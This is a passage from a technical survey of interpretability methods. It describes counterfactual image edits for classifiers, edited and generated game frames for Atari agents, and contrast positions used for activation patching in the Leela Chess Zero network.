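### Learning a path between categories

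LeapFactual and CounterFlow use flow matching, which trains a network to move points so that one collection gradually turns into another. The network learns the direction and speed for each point. In LeapFactual, the points are latent vectors. Its "lift" step moves a picture's latent vector toward random noise while the network is given the classifier's current label, and its "land" step moves the vector back while the network is given the target label. Cao and colleagues prove that, after ideal training, the lift removes exactly the information that the label supplies. For handwritten digits, the two steps together would replace the digit and keep the handwriting style.

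LeapFactual changes the picture in many partial leaps and checks the classifier's output after each, because one full leap could change the picture more than necessary. It reached the target digit in 98.7% of cases. It doesn't need the classifier's gradients, so a person who labels each picture could replace the classifier.

The method can also continue after the decision has changed, by making each landing slightly stronger than the lift before it. Cao and colleagues tested this with a galaxy-shape classifier trained on only 20% of the training data. They added edited pictures to its training set, each labelled with its target category. Edits that stopped when the decision changed lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while edits that went further raised it to 82.4%. The first kind had apparently changed the classifier's decision before the pictures showed the new category.

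CounterFlow moves pixels directly from the original picture to the edited one. For training, Sevellec and colleagues pair each picture x₀ with a similar picture x₁ that the classifier puts in the target category. A point on the straight line between them is

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1

and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from x_t, t and the two categories. An extra loss pushes the result toward the target decision. To edit a new picture, CounterFlow follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 in 40 steps. On small colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, every edit reached the target category, compared with 16% for FastDiME.

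In most of the paths shown, the decision changes early, and the remaining steps make the picture a more convincing example of its new category. The final picture therefore contains many changes that the decision did not require. An earlier picture from the path would make a more minimal contrast pair, provided that it still looks real and isn't right at the point where the decision changes.

### One edit along one direction

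DiDAE, which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the gradual search with a single calculation. An encoder, often CLIP, turns the picture into a vector z. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. A dictionary contains directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the space of these vectors, ideally one for each concept, such as blond hair. DiDAE describes the picture by how far it extends along each direction:

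z ≈ average + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

To edit concept k, it changes one coefficient from cₖ to c′ₖ:

z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)vₖ

The new value is the coefficient's maximum or minimum across a separate set of real pictures. This keeps the coefficient within the range of the data, but the combination of coefficients may still not occur in any real picture.

A diffusion model then decodes z′ into a picture. The vector doesn't record every detail of the original, such as the exact pose and texture, so DiDAE stores these details separately. It adds noise to the original at each noise level and records the corrections the decoder would need to get from each level to the next lower one. Replaying the corrections with the unedited vector returns the original almost exactly, and replaying them with z′ produces the edited picture.

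The dictionary can come from labelled attributes, from the directions in which the vectors vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. DiDAE makes 47.8 edits per second on the pictures of squares, compared with 0.02 for SCE. On tissue samples, where decoding takes longer, it makes 0.35 per second, about 17 times as many as SCE.

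To find out which directions a classifier uses, Bender and colleagues rank them by tested edits:

1. Approximate the classifier by a formula P(z) = w·z + b that uses as few directions as possible. These directions are the candidates.
2. For each picture and candidate, move the coefficient to the limit that brings P closer to changing sign. If the sign doesn't change, skip the picture.
3. Decode the edited vector and run the real classifier on the resulting picture.
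4. Encode that picture again. Count a verified flip only if the decision changed and the coefficient moved in the intended direction.

In step 2, P reaches zero when the coefficient changes by −P(z) / (w·vₖ). For example, if P(z) is 3, w·vₖ is 0.5 and the coefficient is 7, the coefficient has to fall by 6, to 1. That is possible if its smallest value in the real pictures is 0. If the smallest value is 2, the coefficient can't fall far enough, and DiDAE skips the picture.

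### Freight cars and railway tracks

Bender and colleagues applied the ranking to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. The classifier is linear and takes the output of DINOv3, a large vision model, as input. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's space, so they did not have to train a dictionary or an image generator for this classifier.

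Ranking the directions by verified flips put one labelled "bin" first. The edited pictures showed that it changes the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Railway tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers use graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the finding about tracks was new. Looking for the directions that respond most strongly to the photographs would not have helped, because the dominant one represents trains, which appear in both categories.

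The pictures also showed that the "tracks" direction actually stands for a central view down a receding line. The edits often left no car in the picture, and the classifier still labelled these empty tracks "freight car".

To repair the classifier, the researchers generated pictures in which only the shortcut had changed. They added these to the training data under their original labels and continued the training. They measured accuracy in four groups, freight and passenger cars with and without tracks, and took the average:

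| Classifier | Shortcut | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight or passenger car | Tracks, found by the ranking | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet, planted by the researchers | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Natural surroundings | 57% | 64% |
| Pictures of three-digit numbers | A second number, planted by the researchers | 74% | 87% |

For the freight cars, this removed about a fifth of the remaining error. But the test included only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the classifier had misclassified one of each. One freight car from that group changes the average by 0.9 percentage points, and one passenger car changes it by 1.5 points, so an improvement of 0.8 points could depend on a single photograph.

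The fireboat result is stronger evidence that the method works, because the researchers knew the right answer. They had kept only training pictures in which fireboats had a water jet and lifeboats did not. The method ranked the water jet first. The repair raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a jet, where the shortcut would mislead, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one.

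This case also shows why the final checks are necessary. The linear formula predicted 444 flips for the water jet, but only 109 occurred in the real classifier and 92 passed the last check. A direction labelled "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 were verified.

### Changes that the generator adds

An image generator learns which features usually appear together. If most blond people in its training data are women wearing makeup, an edit that makes the hair blond may also make the face more feminine and add makeup. The experimenter can't tell from the picture whether the makeup appeared because the classifier responds to it or only because makeup and blond hair usually appeared together in the training data.

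LeapFactual has this problem by design, because its lift removes everything that the label predicts. If goats usually stand on hillsides, the label "goat" also predicts a hillside, so the lift removes the hillside too. CounterFlow learns from pairs of different pictures, so its edits can also include anything that tends to differ between the two categories. Sevellec and colleagues show examples where the background stays the same, but their training loss does not require this.

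When Jeanneret and colleagues added noise to portraits and used a diffusion model to remove it, without guiding the model toward a target decision, the classifier's decision still changed in 8.6% of cases. The edits also altered details such as pendants and hands. Experiments that use guided diffusion should therefore include a run of the same procedure without guidance, as a version of the sham edit described earlier.

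Measuring the problem is harder than it seems. A common score counts how many facial attributes change, and fewer is supposed to be better. Jeanneret and colleagues object that this penalizes a method for revealing several features that the classifier really uses. They propose comparing the changes with correlations in the data:

CD = Σ |c_qa − c′_qa|

Here c_qa is the correlation between the target attribute q and another attribute a in the human labels, and c′_qa is the correlation between the changes to q and a in the edited pictures. Lower scores are better. The formula does not include the correlations that the classifier relies on, so a generator that adds makeup to every blond face, because blond hair and makeup are correlated in the data, would score well even if the classifier ignored makeup.

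*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* takes the opposite approach and penalizes changes to features that correlate with the label but don't cause it. The penalty produces cleaner pictures but makes the method unsuitable for finding shortcuts. If the freight-car classifier relies on tracks, a search that avoids changing tracks will never reveal that reliance.

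DiDAE can test correlated features separately by moving along one direction at a time, but only as far as the dictionary and decoder separate them. Bender and colleagues report that the track edits often rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails, which makes them fat-hand edits. In the 40 verified flips, the intended coefficient moved and the decision changed, but the rails may not have been the only cause.

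### Realistic edits with invisible causes

An edit can make a clear, realistic change to an image and still alter the network's decision for a reason other than that change. When SCE edited images to make a classifier stop detecting a smile, one edit covered the mouth with heavy makeup, and another drew a black outline around the face but left the smile unchanged. The edited image alone doesn't show whether the second edit reveals an odd feature that the classifier uses or exploits a weakness unrelated to faces.

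Testing an edit on a second classifier rules out flaws specific to one set of weights, but two classifiers trained on the same data can share a weakness. A shared weakness probably explains why SCE's painted masks and textures scored so well. Bender and colleagues warn that such patterns could also fool the separate network that measures which features changed.

The measuring network can also give one method an advantage. For portraits, Bender and colleagues trained theirs on the same attribute labels that define DiDAE's directions, which they acknowledge helps DiDAE in several scores.

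They put the most trust in testing whether retraining on the edits makes the classifier more accurate on real pictures, because they reason that a meaningless pattern teaches it nothing. However, this test reveals little about any single edit. DiME found an edit that worked on both classifiers for only 8% of the pictures of squares, yet retraining with DiME removed 69% of the errors. A few good edits may have been enough. With contrast pairs, every pair contributes to the result, so inspecting a random sample is more useful. Bender and colleagues do this by displaying 16 portraits drawn at random with every attempted edit.

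An edit that doesn't change the decision can also be misleading, because the classifier may still use the edited feature. The portrait classifier relied about equally on hair colour and sex, so changing only the hair left sex as a cue and made the outcome close to 50/50. The original and edited images can still be used for activation patching, which needs a clear gap in log odds between them but not necessarily a different decision.

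### From image features to components

LeapFactual, SCE, CounterFlow and DiDAE evaluate their edits by the images and the classifier's output. They can show that a classifier responds to tracks in the image, but not where in the network it does so. DiDAE's directions don't show this in the freight-car case either, because they are in CLIP's embedding space and the classifier uses DINOv3 features.

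When a linear classifier reads the same encoder that DiDAE edits, a direction is also a location inside the network, at the encoder's output. To test how much depends on that location, Bender and colleagues removed the unwanted direction from the encoder's output and retrained the linear classifier. This eliminated 53.4% of the errors on the squares and 22.6% on the portraits, while retraining on edited pictures eliminated 84.7% and 70.6%, respectively.

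They conclude that the encoder stores the same concept in several redundant directions, so the classifier can use the others after one is removed. This resembles the OR gates that hide components from one-at-a-time tests. However, only one of the two methods gave the classifier new training pictures, so the comparison doesn't test redundancy alone.

Experimenters have already used generated images to locate components, choosing the edits in advance. Żukowska and colleagues traced connections with inpainted photographs, and Golovanevsky and colleagues used inpainted pairs to compare processing blocks. Edits found by a search could be used the same way, with the generator's unedited reconstruction as the clean input. As with edits made by hand, an experimenter can patch single tiles only if the edit leaves the layout intact, and the track edits often changed it. Edits made using the network's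 own gradients need another check, because the search may favour the pathways that are easiest to disturb. Patching with a second set of pairs, made without those gradients, would show whether the same components still matter.

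## Atari agents: editing the game or generating the frame

Atari games let experimenters compare two ways of building contrast inputs for the same kind of network. The networks are agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. At each step, an agent receives the screen and chooses an action, such as moving left or shooting. To find a screen on which it would act differently, experimenters can change the game and let the program redraw the screen, or train an image generator to draw one.

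### Forty-six claims from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues set out to test claims that other researchers had drawn from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers interpreted a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims had any further experimental support.

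One of the three claims concerned Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface for oxygen. The researchers suspected that their agent had not learned to surface when oxygen ran low, so they ran it through more games and found that it died mainly of suffocation. For the other two claims, they edited the screen. In Ms Pacman, they added a pellet beside a path that the agent had followed in training, and the agent left it uneaten and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Both results suggest that the agents had memorized a routine.

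Some other claims were too vague to test, such as that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim state which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change those objects and check the prediction.

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, then moved bricks, enemies and other objects by changing the game's state. They made these changes in ToyBox, a re-implementation of popular Atari games that *ToyBox* (2018) introduced for testing agents. A later paper, *Toybox* (2019), describes versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders whose settings researchers can customize.

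### Tunnels, scores and enemies

A well-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. In one frame that Atrey and colleagues examined, the saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel. If the agent recognizes tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall moves. When they shifted the wall sideways, the highlight grew weaker to the left and stronger to the right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They then mirrored the bricks, either alone or with the ball and paddle, and neither edit reproduced the original pattern around the mirrored tunnel. The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

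This shows that the agent doesn't treat all tunnels alike. It may still aim at some of them, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that had learned to use tunnels on only one side could produce the same maps.

In Amidar, the player travels along a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have learned to look up its next move from the score. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and averaged 50 samples of 1,000 time steps. Every change reduced the total reward, usually because the agent died early, yet the score stayed about as salient as before. The table shows how closely the change in reward tracked the change in saliency, for maps made by masking whole objects:

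| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | Below 0.001 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | Below 0.001 |
| One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |

According to the paper's main text, only one of these four correlations is significant, but by the p-values in its appendix, shown here, three are. Even the largest still accounts for less than 8% of the variation, so the maps poorly predicted how much the agent's play would suffer.

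The drop in reward is better evidence of the agent's dependence on the displayed score than the maps are. But a real score does not fall steadily or jump to random numbers, so the strangeness of the sequence may cause some of the drop.

The third experiment tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of Amidar and found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency in the object-masking maps. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away, and the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04.

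In maps made by blurring small regions during normal play, all five enemies were more salient when they were near, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only one of the five correlations was significant, at −0.13. Most of the original pattern may therefore have come from something that usually accompanies nearness. However, the p-values imply much smaller samples for the moved enemies, so the test could have missed a weak effect. As in Breakout, the result concerns the maps and doesn't show that the agent ignores how close its enemies are.

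### Changing the memory of the original games

ToyBox covers only a few games because programmers have to rewrite each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoids the rewriting with HackAtari, software that runs the original games and overwrites values in the console's memory. HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

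One variation tests which object a Pong agent uses to return the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height nearly always indicates the ball's height. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent uses all three. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that agents rely on the opponent's paddle and play worse when it is hidden or moves differently. HackAtari can separate the ball's position from the opponent's by holding the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball travels toward the agent.

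Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on game variations that should be easier than the originals or equally difficult. Even IMPALA, which coped best of the agents that learn directly from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games. More than 120 people each played one game and its variation, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games.

The human scores show that most of the variations are no harder than the original games, so added difficulty does not explain the agents' failures on those variations. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, where the edit separates two specific cues, but less clear for Space Invaders, where one variation moves the player's shields by 1 or 3 pixels. An agent that fails there may be sensitive to small unfamiliar changes without using the shields' exact position as a shortcut.

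A total score also can't locate a single decision, because the edited game and the original soon diverge. To build a contrast pair, an experimenter would change the opponent's paddle at one moment and compare the agent's next action with and without the change.

### Drawing a frame for another action

Editing a game requires a hypothesis about which object to change. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, proposed a method that instead draws a slightly different frame for a chosen action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, describe the method in more detail and test it on more people. It has four parts:

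1. The agent's own network turns the four most recent frames into a vector z of 256 numbers. Its last layer turns z into a probability for each action.
2. An encoder compresses the current frame into 16 numbers. Its training makes it as hard as possible for another network to predict the agent's action probabilities from them, so they should describe only what doesn't bear on the action.
3. A generator learns to redraw the frame from these 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to infer from the probabilities whatever the 16 numbers leave out.
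4. An autoencoder compresses z into a shorter vector w of 128 numbers and restores it. Its training discourages gaps between the compressed vectors, where a search could end at a vector unlike anything the agent normally computes.

To draw a frame for a new action a′, the method starts from the vector w₀ of the original frames and looks for the w that minimizes:

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | w))

Here p(a′ | w) is the probability that the agent's last layer assigns to a′ after the autoencoder restores z from w. The distance term keeps w close to the original. The logarithm term favors a high p(a′ | w), falling from −0.7 at 50% to −4.6 at 99%. The generator then draws a frame from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

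The generated frames can be easy to interpret. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the original frame, and an alien is missing from the frame generated to make the agent move right. But a generated Seaquest frame contains two submarines, although the training data never showed more than one, and small objects such as shots sometimes vanish.

A more basic problem is that the search ends with a set of action probabilities, which the generator only illustrates with a frame. Training never checks whether the agent would choose a′ on that frame. The search also measures distance in the agent's own activations, so the choice of input depends on the network under study.

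### What people learned from generated frames

In a 2019 study, Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate the realism of Space Invaders frames from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. They report no significant difference between the real and generated frames, but with a gap of almost a full point, that is weak evidence that the two look equally real. They also asked the participants how well they understood the agent before and after seeing the generated frames. The ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7.

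The 2021 paper adds a more objective test, in which 60 participants had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The researchers had hidden the flawed agent's ship from it, but the two agents scored about equally well. Half of the participants saw generated frames. The other half saw the nearest real frame, selected from 25 million frames of play, on which the agent took a different action.

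| Frames shown | Found the flawed agent from video alone | Found it after seeing the frames | Also named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The nearest real frames were all valid but often far from minimal. Some showed extra aliens or a game that had just restarted, and in one the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. People learned more from imperfect frames that changed less. This trade-off may differ for activation patching, because a person can overlook a blurred alien but the blur still enters the network and may change its activations.

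The task was also unusually easy. The generated frames for the flawed agent never moved the ship, so participants could find the flaw by noticing which object stayed put, even if the frames didn't change the agent's action.

### Actions as image domains

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator more directly for the intended action. It treats the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. All frames on which the agent moves left form one domain, those on which it moves right form another, and the generator translates between them.

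They used StarGAN, an existing design that handles several domains with one generator. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. The generator's training rewards frames that look real to the discriminator and that it assigns to the intended action. A third term turns the reversibility check described earlier into a training goal:

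‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

Here s is the original frame, a is the original action, and G(s, a′) is the frame translated to action a′. The term trains the generator to preserve details that don't affect the action.

The method needs only frames and the agent's actions, not the agent's activations. Because agents repeat the same routes and use some actions far more than others, Huber and colleagues removed duplicate frames and balanced the actions. Without this preparation, the success rate for one agent fell from 59% to 45%.

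Across three Ms Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents, the generated frames produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases. Frames from Olson's method did so in 17% to 28%. Since the agents had five or six actions, frames unrelated to the intended action would succeed about 17% to 20% of the time. Both Space Invaders agents came from Olson's 2021 study, including the flawed one that 90% of participants had identified. A frame can therefore help people diagnose an agent even if it fails as a contrast input.

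Huber and colleagues also tested whether people could work out the strategies of three Ms Pacman agents. One agent had learned to eat ghosts, one to eat power pills, and one to survive. Participants scored one point for each agent if they identified the object most important to its strategy. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 without generated frames, 1.18 with Olson's method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers excluded 7 of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and none in the group without generated frames.

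This understanding did not help participants choose which agent should play for them if they wanted more points or a longer game. It also did not make them more satisfied with the explanations, and some complained about visual artifacts.

### Four frames that must agree

Atari agents usually receive the current frame and the three before it, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Suppose a Pong ball appears at columns 40, 44, 48 and 52 in four successive frames, so it is moving right at 4 pixels per frame. If an experimenter moves the ball up 10 pixels in only the newest frame, the ball appears to jump suddenly. To change the ball's height but keep its motion, the experimenter has to move it up by the same amount in all four frames. To reverse its direction but keep its current position, the experimenter has to redraw only the three older frames.

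Olson's generator and GANterfactual-RL both draw only the current frame. To test a generated frame on the agent, Huber and colleagues stacked four copies of it. The ball or the ghosts seem frozen in such a stack, so the agent may change its action because of the missing motion, whatever the generator changed. A simple control would be to stack four copies of the original frame too and see whether that alone changes the action.

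Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, criticize the copied frames and generate all four together. Their discriminator receives the whole stack, so it can penalize motion that doesn't look real, though it can't guarantee that the motion follows the game's rules. They also train the generator on the agent's own response to the generated stack. To keep edits small, they add a penalty based on a saliency map m, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

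Σ |s − s′| (1 − m)

The penalty for changing a pixel with a saliency of 0.9 is a ninth of the penalty for the same change to a pixel with a saliency of 0.1. This concentrates the edit in highlighted regions, but experiments by Atrey and colleagues give reason to doubt that such regions show what the agent uses. If the map misses an important object, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change it.

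Both evaluations report how often the agent took the intended action. The papers call this "validity", although it doesn't measure whether a frame could occur in the game.

| Evaluation | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, Ms Pacman | 20–28% | 46–59% | Not tested |
| Huber and colleagues, Space Invaders | 17–18% | 53–70% | Not tested |
| Samadi and colleagues, Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
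| Samadi and colleagues, Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Samadi and colleagues, Ms Pacman | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

The two evaluations give very different results for Olson's method, which had a 100% success rate for four of the six agents that Samadi and colleagues tested on Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. They attribute these scores to the generator overfitting and drawing repeated scenes. Once a generator has found one screen that makes the agent move left, it can score perfectly by drawing that screen every time, however little it resembles the original. SAFE-RL changed far less of the picture in these two games but failed about half the time or more.

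Editing the game doesn't entirely remove the problem of stacked frames. Just after the experimenter changes the game's state, the agent's stack still contains earlier frames, so an enemy that the experimenter has moved will seem to have jumped until those frames drop out.

### Newer generators and a combined approach

There is still little work on generated frames for agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that explain a decision by showing a different state. The survey reproduces a frame from Olson's method that is meant to make Ms Pacman move left, but Ms Pacman is missing from the frame. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers had still applied such explanations only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

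Recent improvements come from world models, networks that learn how a game changes from one moment to the next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains one to run backward. If a user expected a different action, the model generates an earlier state in which the agent would have chosen it. The game's dynamics link this state to the current one, whereas Olson's generator only has to produce a plausible image. In a user study, people who saw these states were better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

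*Look Back* (2026) adapts a diffusion world model to a game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles. The researchers measured composition and effectiveness, as others had done for edited photographs, along with realism and minimality. These checks would reveal many faults that a success rate would not. However, the researchers used the generated frames to train agents, not to find which part of the screen an existing agent's decision depends on.

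Until generators become more reliable, their frames are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. If an agent seems to stop shooting when a particular alien is missing from a generated frame, an experimenter with access to the game can remove that alien in the game itself. The cleanest test would start two copies of the game from the same earlier moment, one with the alien and one without, and feed both the same actions until the edited copy has produced a full stack of four new frames. Both stacks would then show coherent motion, and every difference between them would follow from the missing alien. If the agent still acts differently on the two stacks, the generator's artifacts can't be the reason, and the stacks can serve as a contrast pair for activation patching.

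## Chess: legal edits that a weaker network overlooks

A program can easily edit a chess position by adding, removing or moving one piece and checking the result against the rules. Edits that test something interesting are harder to find, because most small changes either leave the best move unchanged or spoil it for a reason a beginner would notice. Jenner and colleagues found the exceptions by comparing how a strong network and a much weaker one responded to the same edits.

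Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead. The full engine combines the network with a conventional search program that plays out possible continuations of the game. They left out the search and studied only the policy network, which receives a position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass. A slightly smaller version of this network, playing without search, has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings. The network might get this strength by looking ahead, or it might have learned many rules of thumb about the current position, for example that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good.

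The network is a 15-layer transformer with one vector for each square. It computes a move's logit from only two of the final vectors, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves on their squares in the same way. If so, the activation on a square where a piece will land later should affect the current decision, even if that square is empty now.

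Here, each player's turn counts as one move. The network has to choose the first move, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

### Selecting the puzzles

The clean inputs are puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of play. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and filtered them with the help of Little Demon 2, a chess network with 390,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if:

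- the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%;
- Leela gave each of them at least 50%;
- the weak network gave the opponent's best reply at least 50%, so that the line was largely forced.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. Two later studies that reused the method give stricter limits for the weak network: 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore check the published code.

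Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela fails because their methods test for one particular line of play inside the network. If Leela solves a puzzle and represents a line at all, that line is probably the correct one, but if it fails, it may have represented any of many wrong lines.

### Building the contrast position

At first, the researchers patched in activations from other positions chosen at random from the dataset. Jenner and colleagues report that this made many parts of the network seem important, so it located little. Small edits made by hand, which changed the best move for a reason that was hard to see, worked much better. The following procedure automates them:

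1. Generate every position that results from one of three edits: adding a pawn of either colour to an empty square, removing a pawn, or moving any other piece to an empty square. This usually gives a few hundred candidates.
2. Discard illegal positions, such as those where the player to move could capture the enemy king.
3. Keep a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
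4. Discard it if the weak network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2.
5. Discard it if the position becomes much better for the player to move, meaning that Leela's estimated probability of winning minus that of losing rises by more than 0.1.
6. From the remaining candidates, choose the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities the least.

The last step measures change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the weak network's probabilities for a move before and after the edit, and m is their average, the divergence is

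½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

summed over all moves. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing and about 0.69 if the two sets of probabilities have no move in common.

In every pair, Leela's probability for the best move falls from at least 50% to below 10%, a drop of at least 2.2 in log odds. The weak network's log odds for that move can fall by at most 0.2, equivalent to a drop in probability from 5% to about 4%.

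The rule check in step 2 tests legality but not whether a game could reach the position. For instance, step 1 may move a bishop from a light square to a dark one, which no bishop can do in play.

### Why the weak network has to miss the edit

Both networks have presumably learned simple rules of thumb. If an edit puts a pawn where it can capture the piece that was about to move, those rules are enough to change the weak network's output by making the move look worse. Patching with such a pair would find the components that detect attacked squares. An edit that barely changes the weak network's output probably leaves these simple cues unchanged too. Leela's rejection of the move is then more likely to depend on something the weak network doesn't compute.

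Bender and colleagues favoured image edits that also worked on a second classifier, whereas Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose edits that work on only one network. Their filters also rely on Leela's own evaluation that the original move has become bad, without confirmation from an independent chess engine. Some of the pairs could therefore contain positions that Leela simply misevaluates. But there is no reason for the effects of such errors to concentrate on the squares of the correct future moves, which come from the puzzle database and not from Leela.

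The method isolates whatever makes Leela stronger than the weak network. That may be look-ahead, but a larger network may also have better rules of thumb, including ones that cover several moves.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

In the position introduced earlier, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. This opens the h-file, the column along one edge of the board, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

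The edit changes the square h6. Checkmate along the h-file needs an empty path from h4 to the black king, so the contrast position presumably has something on h6 that blocks the rook, such as a black pawn. White would then lose a knight for nothing. A pawn there doesn't attack g6, the knight or the rook, so one has to look two moves ahead to see why it spoils the knight move.

The table shows how the filters apply to four possible edits. The numbers are invented, and in this example f7 is empty and Black still has a queen.

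| Edit | Leela's probability for the knight move | Change in the weak network's log odds | Change in winning minus losing probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pawn added on a3 | 90% | 0 | 0 | Rejected: the move is still good |
| Black pawn added on f7 | 3% | −0.9 | −0.6 | Rejected: the weak network responds |
| Black queen moved to where White can take it | 4% | −0.1 | +0.3 | Rejected: another move has become better |
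| Black pawn added on h6 | 4% | −0.1 | −0.7 | Kept |

The pawn on f7 would also ruin the combination, because it could capture the knight on g6 and leave the h-file closed. But it attacks that square directly, so a network can respond to it without look-ahead.

### What the pairs located

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the contrast position into the clean run, one square and one layer at a time. The design of the experiment and the network explains why the edited square matters in early layers and the first move's target matters in late layers, but not why the third move's target matters in the middle layers. Patching the third move's target at layer 10 has an average effect of 1.88, more than three times the comparison figure of 0.55. The comparison is strict because it averages the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle.

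The target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply would not lower the network's evaluation of the first move.

They then patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads. Patching L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other. For each position, a head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much information each square receives from each other square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (h4 to g6 in the example).

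To test this route, the researchers set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The result fits the patching experiment, where the third move's target mattered most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target mattered more after layer 12.

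Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Their weights follow how a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" connects squares that a rook could travel between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. In the heads for the piece making the third move, they blocked information leaving the move's target square, except along the path of the move itself. If a rook were moving to h4, this would hide what it could attack from there but not that it could reach h4. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

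Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target from the activations. It gives each square y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c

where h_y is the activation on square y, h_t is the activation on the first move's target, and U, V and c are learned. The score has the same form as the one from which an attention head computes its weights. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was the right one in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use, as in the counting experiment, but patching had already shown that the activation on this square affects the decision.

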